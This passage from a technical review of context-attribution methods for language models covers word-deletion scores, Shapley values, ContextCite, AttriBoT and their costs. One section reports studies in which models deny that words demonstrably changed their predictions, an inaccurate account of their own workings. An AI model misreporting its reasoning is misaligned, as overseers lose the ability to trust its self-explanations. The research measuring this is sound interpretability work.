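Despite the pronoun result, the model may still use information about whom a pronoun refers to. After "Maria said that", the word "that" may raise the probability of "she" the most because it makes a subject likely, while "Maria" mainly affects the choice between "she" and "he". The test checks only the top-ranked word, so "Maria" would count as a miss. Yin and Neubig used contrastive scores to isolate the choice of pronoun and found that GPT-2 relied on names and other gendered words.

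### Pivot words

Jiang and colleagues looked at relevance beyond grammar and reference, in the reasoning that models write before they answer. They deleted each earlier word of the reasoning in turn and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-word distributions with and without that word. They also picked out the pivot words, whose deletion changes the top prediction.

For each pivot word, Jiang and colleagues then showed the same model the problem, the reasoning so far with the pivot word marked, and the next word. They asked whether deleting the marked word would change that next word. The measurement had already shown that it would. They call it "phantom context influence" when the model answers no.

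The tests used two Qwen-3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and two Gemma-3 models (12 and 27 billion), with 100 questions each from GSM8K (school maths), TruthfulQA and MMLU. Depending on the dataset, the Qwen models denied the influence of 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, and the Gemma models 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 9B Qwen model denied a larger share than the 4B one on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

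A second version of the test covers whole responses. Jiang and colleagues deleted each prompt word, recorded the change in the response's average log probability, and asked the model whether the response depended on that word. The models answered no for 9.1% to 68.0% of the influential words. These rates are weaker evidence because the prompt described words like "the" and "and" as almost always filler. The prompt about single predictions contained no such hint. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a more neutral wording.

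### Could near ties explain the pivots?

A pivot word need not have a large effect. A small shift can swap two nearly tied predictions, as the deletion of "and" did with "complete" and "significant". *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small random changes to the logits:

share of predictions that flip ≈ ρ(0) × σ / √π

Here σ is the typical size of the change in each logit, and ρ(0) measures how common near ties are. If near ties are twice as common and σ is unchanged, twice as many predictions flip. Deletions are not random noise, but the number of pivot words must similarly depend on how common near ties are.

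Even rounding errors can flip a near tie. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on the same questions with different hardware and batch sizes, which changes how the calculations are rounded. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in models trained to reason at length, and this is the setting in which Jiang and colleagues look for pivots.

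Rounding probably explains few of the pivots, though. *MarginGate* (2026) found that flips caused by changes in batching were rare. Deleting "and" also moved the log odds of "complete" against "significant" by 0.76 bits, while rounding moved those of "know" against "have" by only 0.18 bits in Yuan and colleagues' example.

The side effects of deletion are harder to rule out. Deleting a word also shifts the positions of the words after it and can break the grammar, so a flip doesn't prove that the model used the information the word contributed. Jiang and colleagues compared deletion with a method that keeps positions fixed, but only for whole responses.

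They also checked whether the denials disappear for larger effects by raising the minimum change in the response's log probability from 0.1 to 0.5 nats per token. The share of words that Qwen-3.5-4B denied on TruthfulQA fell from 68.0% to 29.4%, though only 17 words remained. For Qwen-3.5-9B on GSM8K, the share rose from 38.5% to 44.2%, with 43 words left. Many of the denials therefore concern weak effects, but not all do.

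### What a denial shows

The test of single predictions included only pivot words, so the right answer was always yes. A model that gave the same answer to every question would deny either none of the influences or all of them, even if it had no information about its own predictions. The Gemma models' lower denial rates may therefore mean only that they answer yes more readily.

If only 5% of edits change a model's output, always answering "no change" is right 95% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore compares a model's predictions with those of a dummy predictor that always gives the most common answer. It finds that current models have some, but limited, skill beyond this baseline. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed the usual answer of both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 623 to 622, although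 both had predicted that it would make no difference.

A Qwen model has also tended strongly to answer no in another study. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether removing it would change the answer. Removing the hint would have changed the answer in about half the cases, but the model said so only 8.6% of the time. A similar tendency could explain much of the Qwen models' denial of pivot words.

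It's also doubtful that the models are reporting on themselves. Jiang and colleagues put the same questions about GSM8K pivot words to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and people. Each model's answers agreed with those of these outside judges at a Cohen's κ of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. None of the judges had access to the internals of a Qwen or Gemma model. The models' answers therefore look like judgements any capable reader could make from the text, and such judgements often fail to predict which deletions matter.

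Other research is divided on whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do:

- Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked whether a model's answers predict its own word probabilities better than a nearly identical model would. They tested 21 open models and concluded that the models fail to introspect.
- Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. Each model could predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could itself, given the same training data.
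- Li, Guo and colleagues found the opposite with hints. After training, Qwen3-8B described the effect of removing a hint exactly right in 83.4% of cases, against 58.1% for a Llama model trained to predict Qwen's behaviour.

### What people say about the denied words

Three of Jiang and colleagues judged 150 pivot words whose influence Qwen-3.5-4B had denied. They called 87% of the words superfluous to the reasoning step. Each judged a separate set of 50, so their agreement could not be measured.

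The model had to predict whether the next word would change, while the annotators judged whether the reasoning needed the context word. The annotators' verdicts support the claim that words with little meaning can change a prediction, but the model was still wrong every time it predicted no change.

Explanations can get worse even as they agree more with people. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were closer to the evidence people had marked. But prompts that guided the models with rationales brought the edits closer to this evidence while making them less likely to change the decision.

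### Suppressing a word the model calls irrelevant

If a word affects the response but is irrelevant to the problem, the model might do better without it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with single prompt words. They ranked the words by their effect on the whole response, then went down the list asking the model whether each was relevant, stopping at the first word it labeled irrelevant. They set that word's key and value vectors to zero and had the model answer again.

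This raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K by 8.9 points, the largest gain in the paper. The average gain over five benchmarks was 3.9 points for this model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three. The table compares different choices of word on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems.

| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B, AQUA-RAT | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, AQUA-RAT |
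|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Most influential | 44.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| Most influential that the model calls necessary | 71.7% | 64.3% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Most influential that the model calls irrelevant | 81.2% | 73.2% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Random other word that the model calls irrelevant | 75.6% | 72.4% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| Least influential that the model calls irrelevant | 74.5% | 70.5% | 86.1% | 65.7% |

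Suppressing the most influential word does great damage, so high influence alone clearly does not mark a word as spurious. The failure rates don't fit Jiang and colleagues' explanation that the gap between this row and their own method comes mainly from the model's judgement. The model calls the most influential word either necessary or irrelevant, so on each question, suppressing it should give the same response as one of the methods in the next two rows. Those methods fail on 28.3% and 18.8% of GSM8K questions for the Qwen model, so suppressing the most influential word should fail on at most 47.1%, but it fails on 55.8%.

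The rows must therefore draw on different sets of words. Jiang and colleagues mention a "numeric guard" that stops their method from suppressing numbers. If this guard did not apply to the second row, much of the damage there would only show that a maths problem is hard to solve without its numbers, and a fixed rule could have prevented that damage.

The last two rows test the ranking better because they use the same judgements and differ only in which irrelevant word is suppressed. Suppressing a random irrelevant word gains Qwen 3.3 points on GSM8K, so the ranking seems to add another 5.6. The advantage is less certain when the model samples its words instead of always taking the most probable one. Over five such runs on 300 questions, using the ranking raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.6%, while suppressing a fixed list of function words raised it to 77.5%.

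The gain also does not require Qwen to judge the words itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher still when GPT-5.6 (82.7%) or Gemini (83.0%) judged them instead.

Some of the suppressed words came from the instructions on how to answer, not from the problem. They included "sentences" and "final", and for some models "concise" and "short". Suppressing "concise" could lead a model to reason at greater length, which might raise its accuracy even if the word didn't mislead it about the problem. The comparisons in the table don't show whether any gain in accuracy came from longer reasoning or from suppressing misleading words.

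Removing words that seem irrelevant can also lower a model's accuracy. Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o delete from test questions only the function words and punctuation that it classified as safe to remove. The average accuracy of four models still fell from 40.3% to 38.0% on MMLU and from 38.7% to 34.2% on BABILong.

One possible reason is that models store information about other words at these positions. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that in the later layers of two models, ModernBERT and a version of BigBird, the vectors of function words reveal a document's topic almost as well as those of content words. These models read text in both directions, so the result may not fully apply to next-word prediction. If it does, setting the vectors of "the" to zero in every layer could also remove information about the nouns around it.

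## What does removing one word at a time miss?

Removing one word measures its effect while every other word stays in place. If another word supplies the same information, the removed word's score can be zero even though the prediction depends on that information. If two words affect the prediction only when both are present, each word's score can include their entire joint effect.

### Two opposite cases

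Suppose a text mentions twice that a meeting is on Tuesday, and the target is "Tuesday". The model gives the target a probability of 0.9 with either mention or both, and 0.09 with neither. Removing either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores 0 bits. Removing both lowers the log probability by log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.09, or 3.32 bits.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the target, "Paris", has a probability of 0.9 when both "capital" and "France" are present, and 0.09 otherwise. Removing either word lowers the target's log probability by 3.32 bits, and so does removing both. The two words' scores therefore sum to 6.64 bits, twice the effect of removing them together.

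The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the joint effect between the words. A researcher starts without them, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each addition raises the target's log probability. A word's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. Whichever mention of Tuesday is added first gains 3.32 bits and the other gains nothing, so each averages 1.66 bits. "Capital" gains nothing if it is added before "France" and 3.32 bits if it is added after, so it also averages 1.66 bits.

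| | Two mentions of "Tuesday" | "Capital" and "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when one is removed | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Sum of the two single drops | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Drop when both are removed | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Shapley value of each | 1.66 bits | 1.66 bits |

Shapley values divide the joint effect among the words, so they always sum to it. They don't show what happens when one word is removed, because a value of 1.66 bits can belong to a word whose removal alone has no effect or to one whose removal alone has the full joint effect. Comparing the sum of the single-word drops with the joint drop distinguishes these cases. A sum below the joint drop suggests that the words provide overlapping information, and a sum above it suggests that they work in combination.

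Independent pieces of evidence can look redundant when their effect is measured in log probability. In the earlier example of a two-token name, removing both tokens lowered the log probability by far more than the two single removals combined, although the tokens' contributions to the log odds add up. The two mentions of Tuesday, however, are redundant on any scale.

### How often is evidence repeated?

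*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) counted repeated facts in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, the document repeated a needed fact outside the marked evidence in 19.5% of test questions. In another, which supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, an unmarked candidate was enough to establish a needed fact in 28% of questions. A language model labelled the copies, and two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some. Correcting for this raises both rates to about a third.

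They then masked the evidence in six-page inputs and looked at questions the models had answered correctly without masking.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct with the marked location masked | Still correct with all known copies masked | Fact stated once: still correct when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
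| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the questions with copies, masking the marked location didn't change the answer, but masking every copy did. The samples are small, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general. Yuan and colleagues also point out that neither kind of masking identifies which copy the model used.

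Retrieved passages show a similar pattern. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave models six passages with each multiple-choice cybersecurity question. With Qwen3-32B, the top-ranked passage alone recovered 56% to 86% of the accuracy gained from all six, depending on the attribution method. Removing it reduced the gain by only 5% to 25%, so the other five could mostly replace it.

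*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) raises the same problem for linguistics puzzles, where deleting a random example may leave the puzzle solvable. The paper instead scores each example by how many questions would be missing necessary information without it, and estimates this from words that appear in no other example.

Not all context is redundant, though. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) found that on HotpotQA questions, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences. All of these results concern passages, sentences or facts, so they don't show how often single words are redundant.

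### Removing groups

Removing every copy of a repeated fact at once would show how much the fact matters, but someone has to find the copies first. Testing every pair among 1,000 words would take 499,500 runs and would still miss a fact stated three times, because one copy would remain.

Yuan and colleagues automated the search for copies. A model writes down the fact in the location under test, looks for other text that might state it, and checks each candidate before masking it. On the three open models, this lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%, compared with 20–24% when they masked every copy they knew of. Masking every block of text that contained a key number or phrase lowered the share further, to 8–21%, but it masked three times as much of the page, and only 27% of the extra blocks contained a real copy.

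Removing the whole context is a check that requires less computation. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) computes the resulting drop alongside the largest drop from removing a single passage. In the Tuesday example, these would be 3.32 and 0 bits, and the gap would reveal the redundancy. The paper also averages the two largest single-passage drops, because a claim can depend on several passages. That average would still be 0 here, since one passage always remains when the other is removed.

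A researcher can also test each passage alone. TracLLM, one of the four methods that Trinh and colleagues compared, measures how much a passage raises the response's log probability when that passage is the only context. The passage's score is the larger of this increase and twice the leave-one-out drop. Both mentions of Tuesday would get a high score, and so would "capital" and "France". TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings on a measure that combines the accuracy the top passages restore alone with the accuracy lost when they are removed.

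Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) regard the zero scores as correct. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, they credit a piece of context only with information that the rest can't supply, so that repetition doesn't inflate its importance. They give the example of someone asking the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, person B repeats it, and a good explanation of the left turn should credit A and not B. But they also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, so neither A nor B would get credit.

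### Shapley values in practice

Computing exact Shapley values requires the target's probability for every subset of the context words. Twenty words have about a million subsets, so researchers either score units larger than words or estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats each retrieved document as one unit and computes its Shapley value for each output token, which is feasible only for a few documents. One step assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

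*MaxShapley* (2025) makes exact Shapley values easy to compute by changing what they measure. It splits an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by its highest score on each point. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6 on a point, their Shapley values for that point are 0.6 and 0.3. These values divide credit sensibly between overlapping sources, but they measure how well the sources support the answer, not how the model's probabilities change when the sources are removed.

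### Searching for a smallest sufficient set

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest set of context words that still makes the target the model's top prediction, rather than scoring every word. Finding the smallest set takes too long, so the program builds one greedily. It starts with no words, adds whichever word raises the target's probability most, and repeats until the target is the top prediction. In the paper's example, the set already contains "dogs" and the target is "bark". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 41%, "hungry" gives 13%, and "the" gives 4%, so the program adds "loud".

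An ordinary language model predicts poorly from such fragments. When GPT-2 saw only the word "the" at a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on texts with randomly dropped words. The fine-tuning didn't hurt predictions from full contexts, but the explanations describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. The same is true of the explanations for Hase and colleagues' retrained classifiers.

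They tested the method on GPT-2 with short texts that contained a known clue and a distracting sentence. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a dream about a grandmother, and then refers to "the capital", so the model predicts "Tokyo". For the other methods, they added words in order of score until the target became the top prediction.

| Method | Average tokens needed | Sets with no token from the distracting sentence |
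|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 12% |
| Input × gradient | 38.0 | 1% |

Nearly every set from every method included the clue. On 40 examples where exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy sets averaged 1.2 times the minimum length. The table's comparison favours greedy search, the only method in it designed to produce short sets, and doesn't include leave-one-out.

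They also compared the sets with the words that people had needed to guess the last word of 107 story passages. Greedy sets overlapped most with the human choices, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.28 for attention over all layers. But attention did better when every method stopped after five tokens, so much of the greedy method's advantage comes from when it stops rather than from finding better words at the start.

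In the Tuesday example, greedy search would pick one mention and stop. This correctly shows that one mention is enough, but the choice is arbitrary, and a reader wouldn't learn that the other mention exists. "Capital" and "France" are harder for greedy search because neither raises the probability of "Paris" without the other. The search could add several less useful words before it happened to include one of them.

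### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate scores from random removals. Their method usually scores sentences and has three steps:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal chances, and run the model on what remains.
2. Record the log odds of the original response.
3. After at least 32 runs, fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present.

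A sentence's score is its weight in the linear model. The fit uses LASSO, a type of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. They removed the one, three or five sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the response's log probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out. The sentences it picked were also more influential than those picked by Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by giving extra weight to removals that leave almost all or almost none of the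 context.

Good scores should also predict the effect of removing a new random group of sentences. Trinh and colleagues later ran this test on Llama-3-8B. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite and 0.76 to 0.88 for an approximation of leave-one-out. They note that the test favours ContextCite because it resembles the way ContextCite learns its scores.

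A linear model has no term for interactions. Fitted to log probabilities for all four subsets in each of the two invented cases, it gives every word a weight of 1.66 bits, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods diverge with more copies of a word. With five mentions of Tuesday, each has a Shapley value of 0.66 bits but a linear weight of only 0.21, because a random half of the text nearly always contains another mention. LASSO could then reduce the weights to zero.

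Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this failure, and Yuan and colleagues measured it with 128 random removals on Qwen3-4B. The marked evidence ranked 2.7 on average when the document stated the fact once and 13.0 when it contained copies. With copies, the marked evidence got about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together got about as much as a single statement normally does.

Single words seem harder to score than sentences. On a reading test, ContextCite's word-level scores predicted the effects of random removals less accurately than its sentence-level scores did, though word-level ContextCite still did at least as well as the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may depend more strongly on one another than sentences do.

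### What the model already knows

The model's training can also make a piece of context redundant. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 with an encyclopedia article in the prompt and 0.85 without it, the article scores only 0.08 bits, even if it clearly states the capital. Text the model has already written can also make context redundant. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source for the birth year may be scored as having no effect on the second sentence, because the first already contains the year.

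Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what the models had learned. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from three passages in the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection left out of the fine-tuning.

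Scores from ContextCite, TracLLM and AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) shifted lower after fine-tuning, as removal scores should when the model needs the text less. The passage rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models, on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32, so some of the agreement was barely better than chance.

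Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its content. But a removal score measures how much the model's prediction depends on having the passage in its context, and training can change that. Their result is a good reason not to read a low score as evidence that a passage is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the score mismeasured the effect of removal.

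They also tested whether scores could separate passages the model had trained on from new ones. For leave-one-out, they set negative drops to zero and divided each drop by the total. A passage counted as new information if its share was at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. Suppose six passages have drops of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 bits. The positive drops sum to 4, so the shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 7.5%, 5% and 0%. Only the first two reach one sixth, so the other four count as already known.

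All four methods had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 52%. Changing the threshold would not have helped, since the scores of trained and new passages overlapped almost completely. One likely reason is that the rule can't distinguish a known passage from one that is new but useless for the question, or from one that repeats another passage. The labels also record only where a passage came from, not whether the model used it.

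### Words that lower the target's probability

All four adapted methods in that study set negative scores to zero. This makes sense if a researcher wants to know which text supports a response. It also prevents shares of credit that are negative or above 100%. For example, scores of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so dividing each by the total would give the two words 300% and −200% of the credit.

Clipping, or setting negative scores to zero, makes text that lowered the response's probability look the same as text that had no effect. If one passage in a prompt supports an answer and another contradicts it, the clipped scores hide the conflict. Clipping before summing can also change the ranking. The version of TokenShapley that Trinh and colleagues used clips each token's score and then sums over the passage. A passage whose two tokens score 2 and −2 gets 2, and ranks above a passage whose tokens score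 1 and 0. Without clipping, the first passage would get 0 and rank below the second.

Jain and Wallace, and Jiang and colleagues, used absolute values, which are suited to testing whether a word mattered at all but not to explaining why the model chose the target.

Whether a word raises or lowers the target's probability can also depend on the other words present. Suppose a review describes a film as "not bad" and the target is "recommended". Compared with the text without either word, "not" alone lowers the target's log probability by 1 bit, "bad" alone lowers it by 2 bits, and the two together raise it by 1 bit. Removing "bad" from the full text lowers the log probability by 2 bits, so its leave-one-out score is +2. Its Shapley value is zero, the average of −2 when it is added first and +2 when it is added after "not".

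## Can the measure be computed for long contexts?

Computing exact scores takes one extra model run for each removed word, which becomes too slow as the context grows. Researchers can approximate the scores of whole sentences and paragraphs hundreds of times faster. Approximating the scores of single words is harder because a text has many more of them, and researchers have tested this less.

### The cost of exact scores

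Liu and colleagues estimate that a model run takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. In one of their test sets, the average context has 1,249 tokens and 41 sentences. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one run over such a context takes about 175 trillion operations. Scoring every sentence takes 41 more runs, and scoring every token takes 1,249. Doubling the length of the context doubles both the number of pieces to remove and the operations per run, so the total work quadruples.

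A longer response doesn't require more runs. The researcher runs the model on the shortened context followed by the finished response, and that single run gives the probability of every response token. The score for the whole response is the sum of the drops in its tokens' log-probabilities.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image. Scoring 50 regions of the image takes 50 extra runs, because each run covers all 2,000 tokens. Running the model separately for each pair of region and token would take 100,000 runs.

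Some questions require a score for the effect of each prompt or response word on every later response word. With a 1,000-word prompt, a 500-word response and one token per word, scoring each pair in its own run would take 624,750 runs, and that number grows with the square of the response's length. Removing each word except the last once, and recording the probabilities of all later response words in the same run, takes only 1,499 runs.

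Methods that avoid reruns still need more computation or memory as texts get longer. Oh and Schuler's decomposition takes one run, but the number of vectors it processes grows with the square of the text's length. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-order information to gradients, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens. *DeltaTrace* scores a whole response at once, with extra memory that grows only in proportion to the length. On Qwen3-8B, it also recovered more of the relevant evidence than competing methods in six tests with facts hidden in long texts.

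### AttriBoT's four shortcuts

AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates leave-one-out scores with four shortcuts that a researcher can combine.

The first way to reduce the computation is to reuse cached results. In a left-to-right model, the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If a researcher removes the 30th sentence, the model can reuse everything it computed for the first 29 and process only the sentences after the removed one. On average this halves the work, and the scores stay the same apart from rounding. In practice, it made the computation about 1.6 times as fast.

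The second method is to score paragraphs before sentences. The researcher removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the highest scores (perhaps two out of ten), joins them into a shorter context, and scores only the sentences in it.

The third is to use a smaller model from the same family to compute how probable the large model's response is with and without each sentence of the context.

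The fourth, pruning, uses the smaller model only to choose candidate sentences. The large model then rescores the top candidates in a context containing only those sentences.

The table shows the savings for an invented context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each. It lists the number of sentences that a 70-billion-parameter model would process, ignoring the question and the response. A sentence processed by an 8-billion-parameter model counts as 8/70 of a sentence.

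| Method | Work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 50 × 49 = 2,450 | 1 |
| Cached computation | 1,225 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first, two kept | 10 × 45 + 10 × 9 = 540 | 4.5 |
| Smaller model only | 280 | 8.8 |
| Smaller model, then the top ten rescored | 280 + 10 × 9 = 370 | 6.6 |

The first three shortcuts reduce the work in different ways, so their speedups multiply. Together, caching, scoring paragraphs first and using a 1-billion-parameter model would cut the work in this example by a factor of about 630. In the published tests, combinations of the shortcuts were more than 300 times faster than exact scoring and about 30 times faster than generating the response with the large model.

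### How close AttriBoT comes to the exact scores

Liu and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the shortcuts on Llama 3.1 70B, using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. Paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the summed scores of their sentences, which supports scoring paragraphs first. Sentence scores from smaller Llama models correlated with the 70B model's scores at 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 1B model. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model.

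A few very high scores can dominate a correlation, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods order the many sentences that hardly matter. The main test therefore covered only the ranking of pieces with unusually high exact scores, which the researchers identified with a statistical test for outliers. They used mean average precision to measure how near the top each approximate method ranked these pieces. If two outliers rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first outlier and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75.

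AttriBoT had the best trade-off between speed and precision with Llama 70B on all three question-answering datasets. It matched ContextCite's precision with orders of magnitude less computation, and it beat summed attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity with similar or less computation. With Qwen 2.5 72B, however, summed attention did surprisingly well. On HotpotQA, its precision was about ten points higher than with Llama, and AttriBoT no longer had the advantage for the same amount of computation.

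The comparison with ContextCite gives AttriBoT an advantage because the methods were judged on how well they reproduced the leave-one-out ranking. The test by Trinh and colleagues similarly gave ContextCite an advantage because it used random removals.

HotpotQA also marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer. At a 300-fold speedup, AttriBoT's precision in finding these sentences was only 10% lower than that of exact leave-one-out scores. This is encouraging for finding supporting text, though the model may not have used every marked sentence.

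The contexts in these tests were fairly short, averaging 1,249 to 4,116 tokens depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues needed exact scores for comparison, so they cut one dataset's articles to ten paragraphs and left out scientific papers with 60 or more paragraphs. They scored only sentences and paragraphs, not individual words. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that a sentence's score is close to the sum of its words' scores. The two could differ widely in a sentence like "The capital of France is", where two words matter only together.

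A researcher could still apply the idea to words by scoring sentences first, then scoring each word in the three highest-scoring sentences. In the 1,249-token context, that would take about 130 runs instead of 1,249. It would miss words in sentences that scored low because another sentence repeats them. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicate text before scoring.

### A number of runs that doesn't grow with length

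AttriBoT has no guarantee about its errors. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues published an algorithm that has one, provided the model's output changes smoothly enough as pieces of the context are gradually removed.

The algorithm uses the gradual suppression described earlier, in which each piece has a suppression level w between 0 and 1. In every attention head, it multiplies the exponential of the piece's comparison score by 1 − w, then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the earlier example, suppressing the first position by half changes the head's weights from 67%, 24% and 9% to 50%, 37% and 13%. Full suppression (w = 1) has the same effect as deleting the piece while keeping every other word in its position.

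If only piece i fades out, the log probability of the response is a series in w:

φ(w) = φ(0) + a₁w + a₂w² + a₃w³ + …

Removing a piece changes φ by the sum of a₁, a₂ and all later coefficients. One backward pass computes a₁, the gradient, for every piece at once.

The second-order terms are harder to compute. They form a square table in which the diagonal holds each piece's own a₂ and the other entries describe interactions between pairs. Only the diagonal is needed, but for 10,000 tokens the full table has 100 million entries. To avoid computing the whole table, the algorithm shifts all the suppression levels at once in a random direction and measures how the gradient changes.

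This works because the interactions between pieces cancel on average. With two pieces, let the table's rows be (a, b) and (b, c), where a and c are the wanted values and b is the interaction. Shifting both pieces up yields a + b for the first piece, and shifting the first up and the second down yields a − b. The average is a. With many pieces and few random directions, some interactions don't cancel, which causes sampling error. The algorithm estimates which pieces have the largest errors and removes those pieces to get their exact scores. It uses random complex numbers instead of upward and downward shifts so that the same cancellation works for the third-order and later terms.

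The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let the size of the order-r terms be the square root of the sum of all their squared entries, interactions included. The function is stable if, for every positive number B,

size of the order-r terms ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the context. With B = 4, for example, stopping after the fourth-order terms leaves an error of at most α(4)/768. The assumption limits the total over all pieces together, so only a limited number of pieces can have large higher-order terms, however long the text is.

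For n pieces and an error proportional to ε, the algorithm succeeds with 99% probability after a number of model evaluations of the order of

min(n, √log(1/ε) / ε)

Beyond a certain length, a longer context therefore doesn't require more evaluations, but cutting the error to a tenth takes somewhat more than ten times as many. Each evaluation still has to process the whole text, and it takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes gradients and higher derivatives.

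Liaw and colleagues also prove that any algorithm relying only on such evaluations needs at least as many, up to a constant factor, to guarantee the same accuracy for every stable function. This lower bound doesn't rule out faster methods that use other information, such as attention weights or a smaller model's scores.

Their experiment was very small. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short paragraphs and asked what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns, which only the seventh paragraph answers. That paragraph had the largest gradient, so they measured its score by actually removing it and estimated the other eleven scores with the algorithm. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier type of sketch with the same number of random directions. The terms' estimated sizes shrank from first to fourth order, which is consistent with stability.

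They call this a proof of concept and note that removing all twelve paragraphs one by one might be faster. The stability check also left out the one paragraph the answer depended on and used a single context length, so it can't show that α stays constant as texts grow, which the main result requires.

### Training attention to predict removals

Attention weights are available from the run that produced the response. AT2, the 2025 method in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn how much to count each head, gives a piece of context the score

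Σ_h θ_h × (attention from head h to the piece, averaged over the response tokens)

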